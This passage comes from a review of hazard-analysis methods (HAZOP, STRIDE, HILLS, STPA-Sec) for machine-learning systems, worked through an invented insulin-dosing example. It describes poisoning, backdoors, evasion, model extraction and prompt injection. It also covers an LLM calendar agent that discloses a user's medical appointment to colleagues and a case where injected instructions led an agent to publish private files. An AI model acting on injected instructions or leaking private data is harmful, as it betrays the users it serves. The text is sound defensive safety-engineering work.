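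Johnson also reports that it is hard to decide when to stop combining deviations, a problem Wei and colleagues recognised themselves. A real attack often has several steps. Someone might first read the traffic between the meter and the app, then imitate the meter. Eight verbs at six nodes give 48 single deviations, which a team could discuss in an afternoon at two minutes each, but there are 48 × 47 = 2,256 ordered pairs of different deviations. No team would discuss them all, so teams have to choose the plausible sequences from experience, which again requires someone who knows how attackers work.

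*CyHAZOP*, a commercial method for industrial plants from the risk consultancy Risktec, deals with sequences by including the stages of an attack in the worksheet. It divides the plant's network into zones. The guidewords are types of equipment in a zone, such as "engineering workstation" and "control server", and the parameters are initial access, persistence, modification, execution and recovery, which give deviations such as "Engineering Workstation – Initial Access". For the conduits that carry data between zones, the only guideword is "data", and the parameters are confidentiality, integrity and availability.

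An engineering workstation is a thing to study, so it does not meet the HAZOP standard's definition of a guideword. The parameter describes the departure from the design intent instead. This may not bother the workshop participants, and the order of the parameters helps them follow an attack from stage to stage. But a team that works through the stages of an attack has little reason to mention a technician who loads the wrong settings by mistake.

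### STRIDE

STRIDE is probably the best-known set of security guidewords. Loren Kohnfelder and Praerit Garg of Microsoft devised it to help developers think of common attacks on software. Its name comes from the initials of six words, each the opposite of a property a secure system should have. Johnson gives the words and the properties, and the table adds examples from the insulin system.

| STRIDE word | Property at risk | Example |
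|---|---|---|
| Spoofing | Authenticity | Another device passes itself off as the patient's meter |
| Tampering | Integrity | Someone alters a reading on its way to the model |
| Repudiation | Non-repudiation | An engineer denies changing a training record, and no log shows who did |
| Information disclosure | Confidentiality | An outsider obtains earlier patients' records |
| Denial of service | Availability | A flood of requests keeps the model from answering |
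| Elevation of privilege | Authorisation | A patient's account gains the right to change other people's doses |

STRIDE is meant to list things that might go wrong, and analysts often use other methods, such as attack trees, to work out how they could happen. This resembles the division of labour in HAZOP, which may be why safety engineers have found STRIDE easy to adopt. SAHARA, an automotive method, combines STRIDE with a HAZOP-like process, and other researchers have used STRIDE within STPA.

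Some of the six words describe what an attacker does, such as "spoofing", and others describe an effect, such as "information disclosure", which a careless developer can cause as well as a thief. Johnson notes that the same threat can fall into several classes and that analysts may use the words differently. Suppose someone logs in as an engineer, obtains extra rights and alters the training records. One team could record this as tampering, and another as spoofing and elevation of privilege as well. Neither would be wrong, but their worksheets would be hard to compare.

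In 2018 Takao Okubo used STRIDE to analyse threats to self-driving cars. Goromaru reports that Okubo then compared STRIDE with attacks others had reported at Black Hat, a security conference, and found that it was not enough on its own. He added the guidewords "misuse", "takeover" and "unauthorised operation", which includes starting and stopping.

The added words concern what someone does with a working machine. Most of STRIDE's words fit data and user accounts, whereas a car can injure people by starting, stopping or turning at the wrong moment. The insulin pump raises the same concern, and "unauthorised operation" directly suggests someone making it deliver a dose. A workshop needs words that bring such an attack to mind, even if STRIDE could arguably classify it as spoofing, because the attacker sends a false command, or as elevation of privilege. Participants can still overlook an attack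 that fits an existing category.

Okubo's comparison is a useful check because the attacks came from outside his analysis. A team could test a draft list of guidewords for machine learning in the same way, by taking published incidents and asking which guideword, if any, would have led analysts to each one. The check can only use attacks that someone has already reported, so passing it would not show that the list covers new ones. The team also risks adding a guideword after every attack the list missed. Goromaru accepts that security guidewords may have to change as threats do, but considers how to change them an open problem.

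Hayashi and colleagues extended STRIDE to cover accidents by adding guidewords for environmental factors, equipment failure, program bugs and human error. Longer lists are harder to use from memory. Goromaru cites estimates of working memory capacity of about seven items or about four, and Okubo's version of STRIDE already has nine. This limit matters less when a HAZOP leader reads each word aloud than when an engineer works alone or a participant tries to keep the whole list in mind while studying a diagram.

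### Guidewords for engineers without security training

Safety engineers rarely have much training in security, so a list that only specialists can use would help them little. In 2017 Dürrwang, Beckers and Kriesten published the Security Guideword Method for the car industry. Johnson describes a seven-step procedure for producing security requirements, with the inputs for each step. It builds on HAZOP and on ISO 26262, the standard for functional safety in road vehicles.

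Dürrwang and colleagues tried the guidewords on people who knew about safety but were not security experts. According to Goromaru, the participants could then identify information assets and protection goals as security engineers do. An asset is something worth protecting, such as the insulin system's training data, and a protection goal is the property to preserve, such as the data's integrity.

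This is encouraging for a workshop that has no security specialist. But recognising that the training data need protection is only the first step, and an engineer could write down "training data: integrity" without thinking of poisoned records whose labels look correct. Goromaru does not give the number of participants. It would also help to know how well similar engineers do without the guidewords, because people who understand a car's safety functions may identify many of its assets anyway.

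Dürrwang later helped bring the idea back to the chemical industry, where HAZOP began. *Methodology for a combined Safety and Security Analysis based on Classic HAZOPs* (Biernath, Dürrwang and colleagues, 2022) proposed a joint analysis for chemical plants, whose growing network connections expose them to attacks that can affect safety.

### HILLS, a HAZOP for learning systems

None of these lists includes a word for what happens while a model learns. Qi and colleagues addressed this in 2022 with HILLS, a hierarchical version of HAZOP for systems that include machine learning. They presented it as the first HAZOP-like method to consider explicitly how a model behaves internally and how it interacts with the rest of the system. They thought HAZOP works well on relatively simple systems, so they divided a complex system into three levels and applied HAZOP to each separately.

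Their example is an autonomous underwater vehicle that has to find a dock and enter it. When a user gives a command, its cameras and other sensors collect data. The vehicle transmits and prepares the data, then passes them to YOLO, a widely used model that detects objects in images. The vehicle uses the result to work out where things are and plan its path. The published analysis covers only the perception part of this process.

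| Level | Nodes in the underwater-vehicle study |
|---|---|
| System | User, hardware components, data transmission |
| Machine-learning lifecycle | Data collection, labelling, data preprocessing, hyperparameter setting, model deployment, localisation |
| Inside the model | Feature extraction, object detection |

Hyperparameters are settings that developers choose before training, such as how quickly the model adjusts to its errors. The analysts treat each layer of a small model, with up to five layers, as a node. For a larger model such as YOLO, they group the layers into functional blocks and treat each block as a node.

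The analysis begins at the system level, where it largely follows ordinary HAZOP. One deviation on the data link from the camera is "no action", caused by a loss of data from the sensor. If the vehicle does nothing, the current pushes it off course and it may drift into an unsafe area. The suggested safeguards include an acoustic guidance system as a second source of information, a route planned in advance and a rule to keep the greatest safe distance when the vehicle is uncertain.

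The team then analyses the two lower levels, the lifecycle and the inside of the model. Qi and colleagues call problems there latent hazards, because a wrong label or a badly chosen setting cannot cause damage until the vehicle acts on the result. They allow the team to skip the innermost level if it has found and mitigated all hazards at the other two. This could save a lot of time, but a team cannot know that it has found every hazard.

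### The guidewords in HILLS

HILLS changes the meaning of three standard guidewords for the lifecycle level and adds five new ones for the two lower levels. The meanings below follow Qi and colleagues' two tables.

| Guideword | Origin | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Part of | Redefined | A structure, definition or setting is incomplete |
| Less | Redefined | There is a smaller amount of data |
| More | Redefined | There is a large amount of data |
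| Wrong | New | A setting or data value is wrong |
| Invalid | New | A data value or data flow is invalid and may conflict with other components |
| Incomplete | New | A data value is incomplete |
| Perturbed | New | An external attacker has perturbed the data |
| Incapable | New | Part of the data cannot receive a label |

Seven of the eight guidewords describe an effect. Only "perturbed" requires an attacker, and Qi and colleagues call it a special guideword for cases where one is present.

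"Incapable" is perhaps the most useful addition. An underwater photograph may be too murky for anyone to tell whether it shows the dock, and a glucose record may lack the meal times a clinician needs to judge whether the dose was right. In both cases, someone has to decide whether to guess, discard the record or ask for better data. A team using the standard guidewords would not readily consider that decision.

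The other new words are less distinct. "Incomplete" overlaps with the redefined "part of", and "wrong" is broad enough to cover almost any deviation. The published rows also use "wrong value" at the system level, although the word is officially new at the levels below. A broad word can help a team that is short of ideas, but it gives less direction than "late" or "reverse". The redefined "less" and "more" refer to the amount of data, so a training store in which every dose is slightly too high no longer falls under "more", and the team would have to find it under "wrong".

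### What "attacked" returns

The deviation "attacked" contains no guideword from either list. Qi and colleagues explain that they record "perturbed dataset" as "attack" and name the threat as data poisoning. The following rows, slightly reworded, come from their lifecycle analysis.

| Node | Deviation | Latent hazard or threat | Cause | Mitigation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labelling | Wrong label | Low prediction accuracy | Users make mistakes in labelling | Check the labels |
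| Labelling | Incapable label | Low prediction accuracy | The data are incomplete | Check the labels |
| Data collection | Attacked | Data poisoning | The input data are contaminated | Detection based on where the data came from |
| Model deployment | Attacked | Robustness attacks | Someone inserts a calculated disturbance into the input | Defensive distillation |
| Model deployment | Attacked | Backdoor | Someone inserts a disturbance into the input | Explain how the model treats the input |

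The catalogues call "robustness attacks" evasion. Defensive distillation is a way of training a model to be less sensitive to small changes in its input.

In the labelling rows, an engineer can reason from the deviation to the hazard without having heard of the problem before. If some labels are wrong, the model learns from false examples and its predictions become less accurate. The engineer cannot reason in the same way from "attacked" to "data poisoning" or "backdoor", because these are names that the team has to recall from a catalogue of attacks. If no one on the team knows the catalogue, the cell will stay empty or someone will fill it by looking up the entries.

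The causes in these rows add little detail. Qi and colleagues observe that the usual cause is someone perturbing, modifying or contaminating an input, the model's structure, the training or the dataset. This is close to a definition of an attack on machine learning, and it does not help a team find the particular weakness in its own system. The causes listed for robustness attacks and backdoors are almost identical, although the two attacks require very different preparation.

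The difference matters most for the backdoor, because backdoor poisoning requires the attacker to tamper with the training data first. For the underwater vehicle, the attacker might add photographs of rocks with a particular mark, labelled as docks. Months later the attacker paints the mark on a real rock, and the vehicle tries to dock there. The row in HILLS belongs to model deployment and lists only the disturbance in the input, which is the second half of the attack. A team that relied on it would examine the images reaching the vehicle but might never ask who supplied the training photographs.

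A reader who uses the published table as a model for a worksheet will copy the backdoor entry at deployment, and should add another at data collection. The deployment entry can be defended, because the pattern appears after deployment, when a check on the input could still catch it. The published tables are also partial, and the complete analysis is in an online repository, so an entry missing from the paper may be there.

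### Connecting the levels

Qi and colleagues divide the system into levels and use the guidewords to connect the results. If two rows at the same level share a guideword, the team should treat them as strongly associated, even if their attributes differ. If the same guideword appears at two levels, the team should ask whether one deviation causes the other. For example, "no localisation" in the lifecycle analysis might be connected with "no action" at the system level.

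The rule gives mixed results for the word "attacked". It links the attack on data collection with the backdoor at deployment, a connection that the backdoor row leaves out. But it also links data collection with robustness attacks, which an attacker can carry out without touching the training data. Because "attacked" covers every kind of attack, two rows that share it may have nothing else in common. "No" is more informative, since an absence at one stage often produces an absence at the next.

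The rule also depends on everyone choosing the same guidewords. Qi and colleagues concede that selecting guidewords is rather subjective and that experts may describe the same cause with different words of similar meaning. They accept that their way of connecting levels works only in the ideal case of identical guidewords, and they leave other cases to future work. For example, contaminated training data could plausibly be recorded as "perturbed dataset", "wrong dataset" or "attacked". If two members of the same team chose different terms, the levels would not be connected.

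They also sketch a numerical method that uses a Bayesian network, a diagram in which the probability of each item depends on the items that point to it. The items are threats, causes and mitigations, and experts supply the probabilities that connect them. The analysts may set the probability of a threat to 100 per cent if nothing points to it.

That choice amounts to assuming that the attack takes place, so the resulting figures describe how likely the causes and mitigations are once someone attacks. A team could not compare them with the yearly frequency of labelling mistakes unless it also estimated how often attacks occur. The probabilities in the published diagram are only illustrative, and Qi and colleagues call the practical use of such networks an open challenge.

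### How far the study supports HILLS

Qi and colleagues conclude that HILLS can identify hazards and threats related to machine learning. Their case study shows that people who know the field can fill in the worksheet for a realistic system. No second team studied the same vehicle with standard guidewords, with STPA or without prompts. The researchers who designed the method also applied it, so readers cannot tell from the study which entries came from the guidewords and which the researchers would have written down anyway. This doubt is strongest for the attack rows, because machine learning specialists would hardly need a prompt to think of data poisoning.

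The choice of nodes is a stronger reason to use HILLS. Once labelling, preprocessing and hyperparameter setting are separate nodes, the team has to ask what could go wrong at each, whichever guidewords it prefers. The published rows include ordinary mistakes, such as a developer's poor choice of settings and incomplete data cleaning that leaves values out of range.

HILLS also puts labelling mistakes and attacks in the same worksheet. In many organisations, different people handle the two and may never discuss them with each other. A team that reviews both together can notice when one safeguard helps with both. For example, a record of where each training image came from would help trace a careless contractor as well as an attacker. Qi and colleagues list such a record only as a defence against poisoning, so the team would have to recognise for itself that the record also helps with labelling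 mistakes.

The study by Qi and colleagues gives some support for a guideword that mentions attackers. Its workflow diagram marks data transmission as a stage where outsiders could attack the vehicle. But the published system-level rows for that stage, which use the deviations "no action", "part of action" and "wrong value", list only causes that sound accidental: a sensor that stops sending, corrupted sensor data, a hardware breakdown, and conflicting or delayed information. At the lifecycle nodes, the analysts did use "attacked", and every resulting entry is an attack.

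A team could therefore keep the lifecycle nodes of HILLS and replace "attacked" with "wrong" or "learned from false data". At data collection, the worksheet might then list a dirty camera lens as an accidental cause and the marked rocks as a deliberate one. The leader would have to require both entries, or a written reason for leaving one out, because the published rows suggest that even experts tend to list only the kind of cause that the wording suggests to them.

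## Attack entries as loss-scenario prompts in STPA

STPA has a more obvious place for attack names than HAZOP does, because analysts identify unsafe control actions in the third step and their causes in the fourth. Most proposals to use attacks in STPA introduce them in the fourth step, as possible causes in a loss scenario.

### The argument for the fourth step

The argument assumes that the four types of unsafe control action cover every way a control action can be unsafe, and that an attack is a cause of such an action. If both assumptions are true, a catalogue of attacks can add causes to the analysis but not a fifth type.

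In the *STPA Handbook*, Leveson and Thomas (2018) state the first premise directly, calling the four types "provably complete". The reasoning can be reconstructed case by case. A controller either gives an action or does not. If it gives one, the action may come at the wrong time or last for the wrong length of time. Any other hazardous action falls under the remaining type, in which giving the action causes a hazard. This type includes actions that are never safe in the context, amounts that are too large or too small, and actions in the wrong direction. A command for ten units of insulin when the patient needs five falls under excessive amounts, whether a worn meter or an attacker caused it.

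The four types of unsafe control action are complete partly because one of them covers everything the others leave out. They also apply only to actions that appear in the control structure. Suppose the diagram of the insulin system shows the model, the app and the pump, but not the developers who release a retrained model every month. Releasing a model is also a control action, and it could be unsafe if nobody has checked the training data. The four types would not lead the team to this action because it is missing from the diagram. The catalogue entry for poisoning might, if it made someone ask where the model came from. The team would then go back to the second step and add the developers as a controller.

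The rules for writing an unsafe control action support the second premise. Leveson and Thomas require the context to be the true state of the system, not the controller's belief about it. In their example of an aircraft's automatic brakes, "provides Brake command during normal takeoff" is correctly written. They reject a version in which the computer brakes because it wrongly believes that the aircraft is landing, since the false belief is a cause and belongs in the next step. By the same rule, "the model orders ten units while the patient's glucose is low" is a proper unsafe control action, but "the model orders ten units because someone poisoned its training data" is not, since poisoning is only one possible cause.

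Leveson and Thomas treat security as a small addition to the fourth step. For each piece of feedback in a scenario, analysts ask how an adversary could inject, fake, alter, intercept or learn it. In one scenario, the brakes stay off after landing because the computer receives no signal that the aircraft has touched down. The cause might be wheels sliding without turning on a wet runway, a filter that delays the wheel-speed signal, a crosswind landing or a failed sensor. An adversary could cause the same unsafe control action and the same hazard by faking the wheel speed, delaying or blocking the signal, or cutting the power to the sensors.

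As stated, the second premise is slightly too narrow. An attacker could leave the model alone and block a safe dose command on its way to the pump, or alter the pump so that it delivers twice the dose the model ordered. In either case, the model would have done nothing unsafe. These attacks still belong in STPA's fourth step, because it also covers safe control actions that the system fails to carry out properly.

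### Model inversion and language-model agents

Model inversion is a harder case because the attacker's queries may return only correct doses, and nobody injects them. Leveson and Thomas advise analysts to consider whether a hazard is missing when they find an important unsafe action that matches none of those listed. For the model inversion entry, the team would therefore return to the first step to decide whether disclosure counts as a loss.

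If it does, the team needs a control action, most obviously the cloud service's decision to answer a request. The context may include previous actions, so the team could write, "The service answers a request from an account whose earlier requests already reveal much of a patient's record." This fits one of the four types of unsafe control action, so the first premise still holds. But few analysts would think of that context unless they already knew about model inversion. The team therefore needs to hear about the attack before the fourth step, even though the attack is logically a cause.

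An attacker with a stolen copy of the model can also run the queries on their own computer. The service then does nothing while the attacker reconstructs the records. The only unsafe action was the earlier one that let the attacker get the copy, such as a developer sharing a file too widely.

A language-model agent casts doubt on the first premise instead. In an agent, the language model decides which tools to use, such as email, a database or a program that runs code. *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (Doshi, Hong and colleagues, 2026) describes a calendar agent that resolves clashes between appointments. It has three tools, which list events, change an event and send an email. In the example, a user enters an appointment for treatment of a sexually transmitted disease at the same time as a work meeting. Without any attacker involved, the agent moves the meeting and discloses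 details of the appointment in its email to the user's colleagues.

Three tools and four types give twelve combinations, which a team could discuss in half an hour. "The agent sends an email that contains details the recipient has no right to see" is an ordinary unsafe control action. But nobody can list all the contexts, because an email can contain any text and the danger often comes from a sequence of actions. Doshi and colleagues cite a case on GitHub where injected instructions made an agent read private files and then publish their contents. Reading files and publishing text are both routine tasks for such an agent.

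A general-purpose agent is even harder to analyse. Its owner can add new tools after the analysis, and running code is a single control action with an almost unlimited range of effects. The four types of unsafe control action still cover every case, but "the agent runs code where this causes a hazard" gives an engineer very little to work with.

Doshi and colleagues accept this limit and confine themselves to agents with a narrow task, for which they think developers can write precise safety requirements. In their version of STPA, the analyst identifies what stakeholders value, turns each value into a possible loss, and looks for behaviour that could lead to that loss. For the calendar agent, this produces the requirement that emails contain only an event's essential details unless the user explicitly allows more. They then translate the requirement into a rule about which data may reach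 which tool, and want software outside the agent to enforce it.

They tested the idea only in a formal model of such a system. Without the rules, the checking software quickly found sequences in which private data reached an outside email. With the rules and confirmation steps in force, it found none, though it searched only sequences of limited length. The rule does not mention attackers, so it would stop a leak that began with an injected instruction as well as the one in the calendar example. For agents, the prompt injection entry may therefore be most useful for testing such a rule after the team has written it.

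### Where each entry belongs in the control loop

In the fourth step, the leader must decide where in the control loop to introduce each entry. *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios* (Thomas, 2025) offers a suitable scheme, which sorts scenarios into four classes according to the part of the loop that turns something sound into something unsafe. Thomas devised it because practitioners liked the strict form of the third step and found the fourth improvised by comparison.

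| Class | What is still sound | What becomes unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Controller | The model receives a reading that correctly shows low glucose | The model orders a large dose |
| 2. Feedback | The patient's glucose is low, and the meter should report it | The reading that reaches the model does not show it |
| 3. Control path | The model orders the right dose | The pump receives a different order, or none |
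| 4. Controlled process | The pump delivers the right dose | The patient's body responds in an unexpected way |

Thomas illustrates false feedback with the Mars Polar Lander. The lander's legs vibrated as they unfolded during the descent, and the sensors in its feet registered the vibration as a touchdown. The computer then switched off the engines while the lander was still in the air, and it hit the surface at about 80 kilometres an hour. The sensors and the computer had worked as specified. An attacker who faked the touchdown signal at the same point in the control loop would have caused the same crash.

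STPA also distinguishes a controller's process model from its control algorithm. The process model is the controller's picture of the process, such as "this patient's glucose is high", and the control algorithm uses that picture to choose an action. A trained model usually combines the two, so engineers may not be able to tell which one is wrong. The word "model" also causes confusion, because a safety engineer may mean the controller's picture of the patient while a data scientist means the whole trained system.

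| Catalogue entry | Place in the loop | Question for the team |
|---|---|---|
| Evasion | Feedback, and how the controller interprets it | Why might the model receive a false picture of the patient, or misread a true one? |
| Poisoning | The learned model inside the controller | Why might the model have learned the wrong dose for some readings? |
| Prompt injection | Commands to the controller | What can give the controller an instruction, and who allowed it to? |
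| Model extraction | Before the attack on the loop begins | What could an attacker learn in advance, and how? |

**Evasion** can belong to either of two of Thomas's classes, although it is usually described only as false feedback. Suppose the patient's glucose is 60 milligrams per decilitre, where anything below 70 is low. If an attacker changes the reading to 240, the feedback is false and the scenario belongs to class 2. If the attacker changes it to 62 and the model still orders a large dose, the scenario belongs to class 1, because the reading correctly shows that glucose is low and the model misinterprets it. A team that considered evasion only as false feedback would probably recommend better protection for the link and might never test how the model responds to small changes in the reading.

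Poisoning belongs with the causes of loss inside the controller. Leveson and Thomas list three ways a control algorithm can be inadequate: its specification is wrong, its implementation is wrong, or changes over time have made it unsuitable. They then ask whether an adversary could have introduced the flaw. In a system that learns from its own past data, monthly retraining is a change over time, so poisoning needs no new category.

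**Prompt injection** fits STPA's causes less neatly. Leveson and Thomas include unsafe commands from another controller, but they expect the team to have found these already when it examined that controller's own actions. A recipe website is not a controller, so the diagram would not show it as one. Its text reaches the language model as what STPA calls "other information", and the model then acts on it as a command. The team can look for this by checking, for each arrow that carries information into a language model, what would happen if the information contained a command.

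**Model extraction** means copying a model by sending it many inputs and training a second model on its outputs. It doesn't change anything in the control loop, but it matters for safety because an attacker can use the copy to search privately for evasion attacks that work. It therefore belongs at the start of an evasion scenario and makes little sense as a separate prompt.

### A large dose while glucose is low

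The following example covers one unsafe control action, in which the cloud model orders ten units of insulin while the patient's glucose is 60. All the figures and scenarios are invented.

An attacker can give the model false feedback by intercepting the Bluetooth link between the meter and the phone and replacing the reading of 60 with 240. The model then orders ten units. Hallajiyan and colleagues cite real attacks that altered data on such links. The same failure could happen by accident if two family members paired their meters with the same phone and the app sent the wrong person's reading. In both cases, the dose would be reasonable if the reading were correct. Both cases lead to the same constraint, that the pump must not deliver a large dose unless an independent second measurement agrees with the first.

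In the misread-feedback scenario, the attacker changes each of the last twelve readings by two or three per cent. The readings still show low glucose, but the model is vulnerable to this particular pattern and orders ten units of insulin. In the accidental version, a patient has just run a marathon, and the readings are all correct but resemble nothing in the training data. The constraint is that a fixed rule outside the model must block any large dose when the latest reading is below 70.

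*A wrong learned model.* Someone with access to the training store adds several hundred records that pair low readings with large doses, and the model learns to copy them at the next retraining. In the accidental scenario, a clinic's software saves each dose with the wrong time. Patients had low glucose in the morning and took a large dose with lunch, but the records show the dose at the time of the low reading. The fixed rule would block the resulting order in either case. To keep the bad model from reaching patients, a further constraint would forbid developers to release a retrained model until it has passed tests on low-glucose cases that did not come from the store.

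The unauthorised-command scenario requires a language model, so suppose the designers have added an assistant that reads recipes online and enters the carbohydrate content of the patient's next meal into the dosing model. An attacker hides a line on a recipe page telling the assistant to enter 150 grams, and the dosing model orders insulin for a meal far larger than the patient will eat. The same thing can happen by accident if a recipe gives 150 grams as the total for six people and the assistant enters it as one portion. The constraint is that the dosing model must not use the assistant's figure until the patient has confirmed it.

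An attacker preparing for the misreading attack opens an account, sends the model 50,000 invented readings and trains a copy on the answers. The attacker then uses the copy to find the pattern that the misreading attack needs. This preparation has no close accidental counterpart. A faulty app might send the same request 50,000 times, but that would threaten only the availability of the service and wouldn't give anyone a copy of the model. A limit on requests would stop both.

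The basic constraint in this example does not depend on any attack, so a team unaware of poisoning would write the same one. Leveson and Thomas derive constraints at the end of the third step by inverting each unsafe control action, which here gives "the model must not order a large dose while the patient's glucose is low".

The scenarios show how to enforce the constraint. If the check is part of what the model learns, poisoning can remove the check along with the correct doses. A fixed rule outside the model avoids this problem but still fails when the reading of 240 is false, because the rule uses the same reading. The system therefore needs both the rule and a second measurement. Thomas arrives at similar safeguards for the lander: software that cuts the engines only after a landing signal, and a radar altimeter to check that signal.

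The scenarios also have to be complete. According to Leveson and Thomas, the most common mistake in the fourth step is to list single causal factors, such as "loss of power", instead of full scenarios, which can lead analysts to overlook how several factors combine. Catalogues make this mistake easy because "data poisoning" already looks like a finished worksheet entry. The term leaves out who could write to the training store, which records would matter and why a test before release would miss them, all of which the team needs to know to choose a safeguard.

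### Earlier lists of causal factors

STPA analysts used lists of causes for the fourth step before anyone proposed adding attacks on machine learning. Older teaching material on STPA shows a control loop with a label at each point, such as "feedback delays", "measurement inaccuracies", "conflicting control actions" and "changes over time". These labels are close to effect prompts, because an accident or an attacker could produce any of the conditions they describe.

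The *STPA Handbook* arranges the causes as a sequence of questions. A controller may act unsafely because it has failed, because its control algorithm is inadequate, because another controller gave it an unsafe command, or because its process model is wrong. If the process model is wrong, the controller may have received false feedback, misread or ignored correct feedback, or received none in time. The design may also lack the necessary feedback, which is easy to overlook when a team is looking for faults or attacks. In the insulin system, for example, the model has no feedback on whether the patient ate the meal.

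Thomas then asks how a controller's false belief could arise. The controller may not update the belief, may still hold its initial assumption, or may update it on wrong information, too early or too late, or stop or continue updating at the wrong time. He notes that these correspond to the four types of unsafe control action. One could apply the same list to retraining. The developers might not retrain the model after a new insulin product comes onto the market, might retrain it on false records, or might continue to train it on data from a meter that the manufacturer has recalled. Although poisoning is not on the list, an analyst could find it under "wrong information", along with several problems that no attack catalogue would contain.

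Such questions can be quick to answer. In one real project, the system's experts answered Thomas's question about a controller's decision in under 15 minutes, and the question about its feedback took no longer. However, Thomas acknowledges that the formal approach has more steps and rules than the older one and takes longer to teach.

Other lists serve particular industries or tools. Hallajiyan and colleagues describe SafetyHAT as software for the transport sector with its own guidewords for unsafe control actions and causal scenarios. It covers safety problems caused by device failures, not malicious data. WebSTAMP is a web application for both STPA and STPA-Sec that gives users guiding questions about hazardous control actions and their possible causes. Hallajiyan and colleagues object that it relies heavily on what users already know about security vulnerabilities. A question such as "how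 could someone falsify this feedback?" helps a security engineer more than a nurse or a pump designer, and a catalogue entry beneath the question could help people without a security background answer it.

Two older proposals brought security threats into STPA more directly. STPA-SafeSec, which Friedberg and colleagues published in 2017 and tried on a power-grid example, combines safety and security in one analysis and connects weaknesses in the computer network to their physical effects. In 2018 Kaneko and colleagues combined STPA with STRIDE, a list of six types of software threat. STRIDE works well for feedback and commands because words like "spoofing" and "tampering" describe what can happen to a message. It is less helpful inside a trained controller. "Tampering" would cover a change to the stored training data, but none of the six words would lead an analyst to consider that a model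 might misinterpret a reading that is almost correct.

*SAFE and Secure* discusses another hazard analysis method, which describes errors by their immediate effect on a component. The method uses the same effects for an adversary's actions and for ordinary faults, so analysts can separate what went wrong from what caused it. Effect prompts rest on this reasoning, although the paper concerns software-driven systems generally, not machine learning specifically.

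In 2026 work by Hallajiyan and colleagues, the tool SAMD uses attacks on machine learning in the scenario step itself. It builds each prompt from a description of known attacks on machine learning, a record of a known vulnerability and the layer of the device's technology where that vulnerability lies. A language model, rather than a workshop team, then writes the scenarios. Combining these inputs supplies some of what a catalogue entry lacks on its own, because it connects the attack to a specific way into a specific device.

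Hallajiyan and colleagues also give a practical reason for using attacks late in the analysis. They divide STPA-Sec into five steps and judge that manufacturers can do the first three, up to listing the control actions, with their knowledge of the device and of clinical work. The last two require security expertise, which developers of medical machine learning often lack. But the study supports only part of the mapping from attacks to the control loop. It treats every component as a possible entry point for false data but leaves out poisoning and accidental causes, so a manufacturer would need a separate analysis for the family with two meters on one phone.

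Walsh, Schulker and Cunningham (2026), in *Operationalizing Wargaming for STPA-SEC of AI-Enabled Systems*, place attacks in the same step. They name prompt injection, misleading visual patches and poisoning as attacks that traditional systems did not face. They also cite earlier research at their institute, which found that people who stage trial attacks on generative AI often concentrate on the model and lose sight of real-world harm. An attack written as a loss scenario cannot leave out that harm, because each scenario has to end in an unsafe action, or a failure to carry out a safe one, that leads to a hazard.

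### Whether intent can wait

Leaving attacks until the fourth step also reflects a broader view of security. Young and Leveson (2013) introduced STPA-Sec in *Systems thinking for safety and security* to shift attention from threats to the system structure that lets them succeed. In *Safety and Security Are Two Sides of the Same Coin*, Leveson (2020) proposes a single definition that covers both safety and security, and wants security to be about more than protecting information and keeping intruders out. Walsh and colleagues claim that accidents and attacks arise from the same design flaws and differ mainly in malicious intent, so a measure that corrects the flaw may prevent both.

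If this is right, a team can ignore intent until it writes loss scenarios. The dosing example mostly supports the claim, since in four of the five places one constraint addresses both the attack and the accident. Deferring the question of intent also lets the engineers and clinicians complete three steps before a security specialist joins them, without having to guess whether anyone would want to harm a diabetic patient.

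The claim is too strong if it means that every attack has an accidental counterpart, because model extraction and backdoors have none. A more serious objection is that an adversary selects rare conditions and combines them. Suppose the insulin system uses two meters, and each gives a falsely high reading once in a thousand times. If the errors are independent, both meters are wrong together once in a million readings, or about once in nine and a half years at one reading every five minutes. An attacker who controls the phone can change both readings together at any time, and can wait until the patient is asleep, has exercised late and has muted the app's alarms. In a wargame that Walsh and colleagues ran on a drone system, the attackers' ideas likewise included striking while the sensors were degraded.

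In principle, this objection applies less to STPA than to methods that rank hazards by probability. Leveson and Thomas define an unsafe control action by what happens in the worst-case environment, and they tell analysts to keep it on the list even if a safeguard exists. Deliberately muting an alarm is then one way to reach a worst case that the team has already assumed.

In practice, people still decide which scenarios to spend money on. Leveson and Thomas report that real projects have dismissed hazards as extremely unlikely even when there was a reasonable explanation of how they could happen. Thomas illustrates this with the lander. Its legs could all vibrate at the same moment and mislead the software without any touchdown sensor failing, but an engineer might assume that all three sensors would have to fail together and calculate the chance of that as one in a billion. An attacker can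 similarly defeat several safeguards at once, and will look for opportunities to do so.

The team can therefore set aside intent while it collects ways control could be lost, but must consider it before rejecting a scenario as too unlikely or accepting a safeguard as sufficient. It should then ask whether one person could both cause the unsafe action and disable the check against it. If the fixed rule on low glucose runs in the phone app, an attacker who controls the phone can do both. If the rule runs in the pump and uses a reading sent directly to the pump by a separate sensor, the attacker has to break into a second device.

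## Tools that generate attack scenarios from catalogues and vulnerability databases

The last step of STPA has no fixed stopping point, and in STPA-Sec it also requires security expertise that many makers of medical devices lack. Some researchers have tried to address these problems with software that uses a language model to write the scenarios. Hallajiyan and colleagues built SAMD for medical devices that use machine learning, and describe it as the first automated tool to assist STPA-Sec on such devices. They want it used at the design stage, when manufacturers can still choose which brands of meter or camera their software will support.

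### The three stages of SAMD

The analyst supplies the device's control structure, a description of what the device does, and its documentation. SAMD then looks for ways false data could reach the model while the device is in use.

SAMD first lists the technologies in each connected component. Two language-processing programs separately search the documents for seven kinds of item, including communication protocols, operating systems and software libraries. SAMD then merges their results and discards any term that does not appear word for word in the documents, so it cannot list a component that one of the programs invented.

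In the second stage, SAMD looks up each technology in the CVE database, a public register of known security flaws, and keeps the ten most recent records. The language model GPT-4o then classifies each record, yes or no, by whether an attacker could use the flaw to insert or alter data that the device's model relies on. It is instructed to reject flaws that only reveal information or only stop a service.

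The third stage produces one scenario for each remaining flaw. The prompt combines the system description, the path the data take, the flaw, and a known attack on the type of model in the device. The language model fills in a fixed outline that runs from the attacker's preparations to the effect on the patient. The prompt forbids working attack code.

That one item in the prompt is the only source of knowledge about attacks on machine learning. In the evaluation, a separate program, MedAIScout, supplied one attack for each device, so a device's scenarios differed only in the flaw and the technology. The 36 scenarios therefore used only five attack descriptions.

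### Who or what judged the results

Hallajiyan and colleagues tried SAMD on five products that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had cleared. d-Nav recommends insulin doses, IDx-DR detects diabetic eye disease in retinal images, and KIDScore D3 assesses embryos. Of the other two, one measures bone density from CT scans and the other reads pulse and breathing rates from video.

| Output | Reported figure | What the figure counts | Judge |
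|---|---|---|---|
| Technologies | 100% precision | All 30 technologies named in the documents | The researchers, with the help of a text search |
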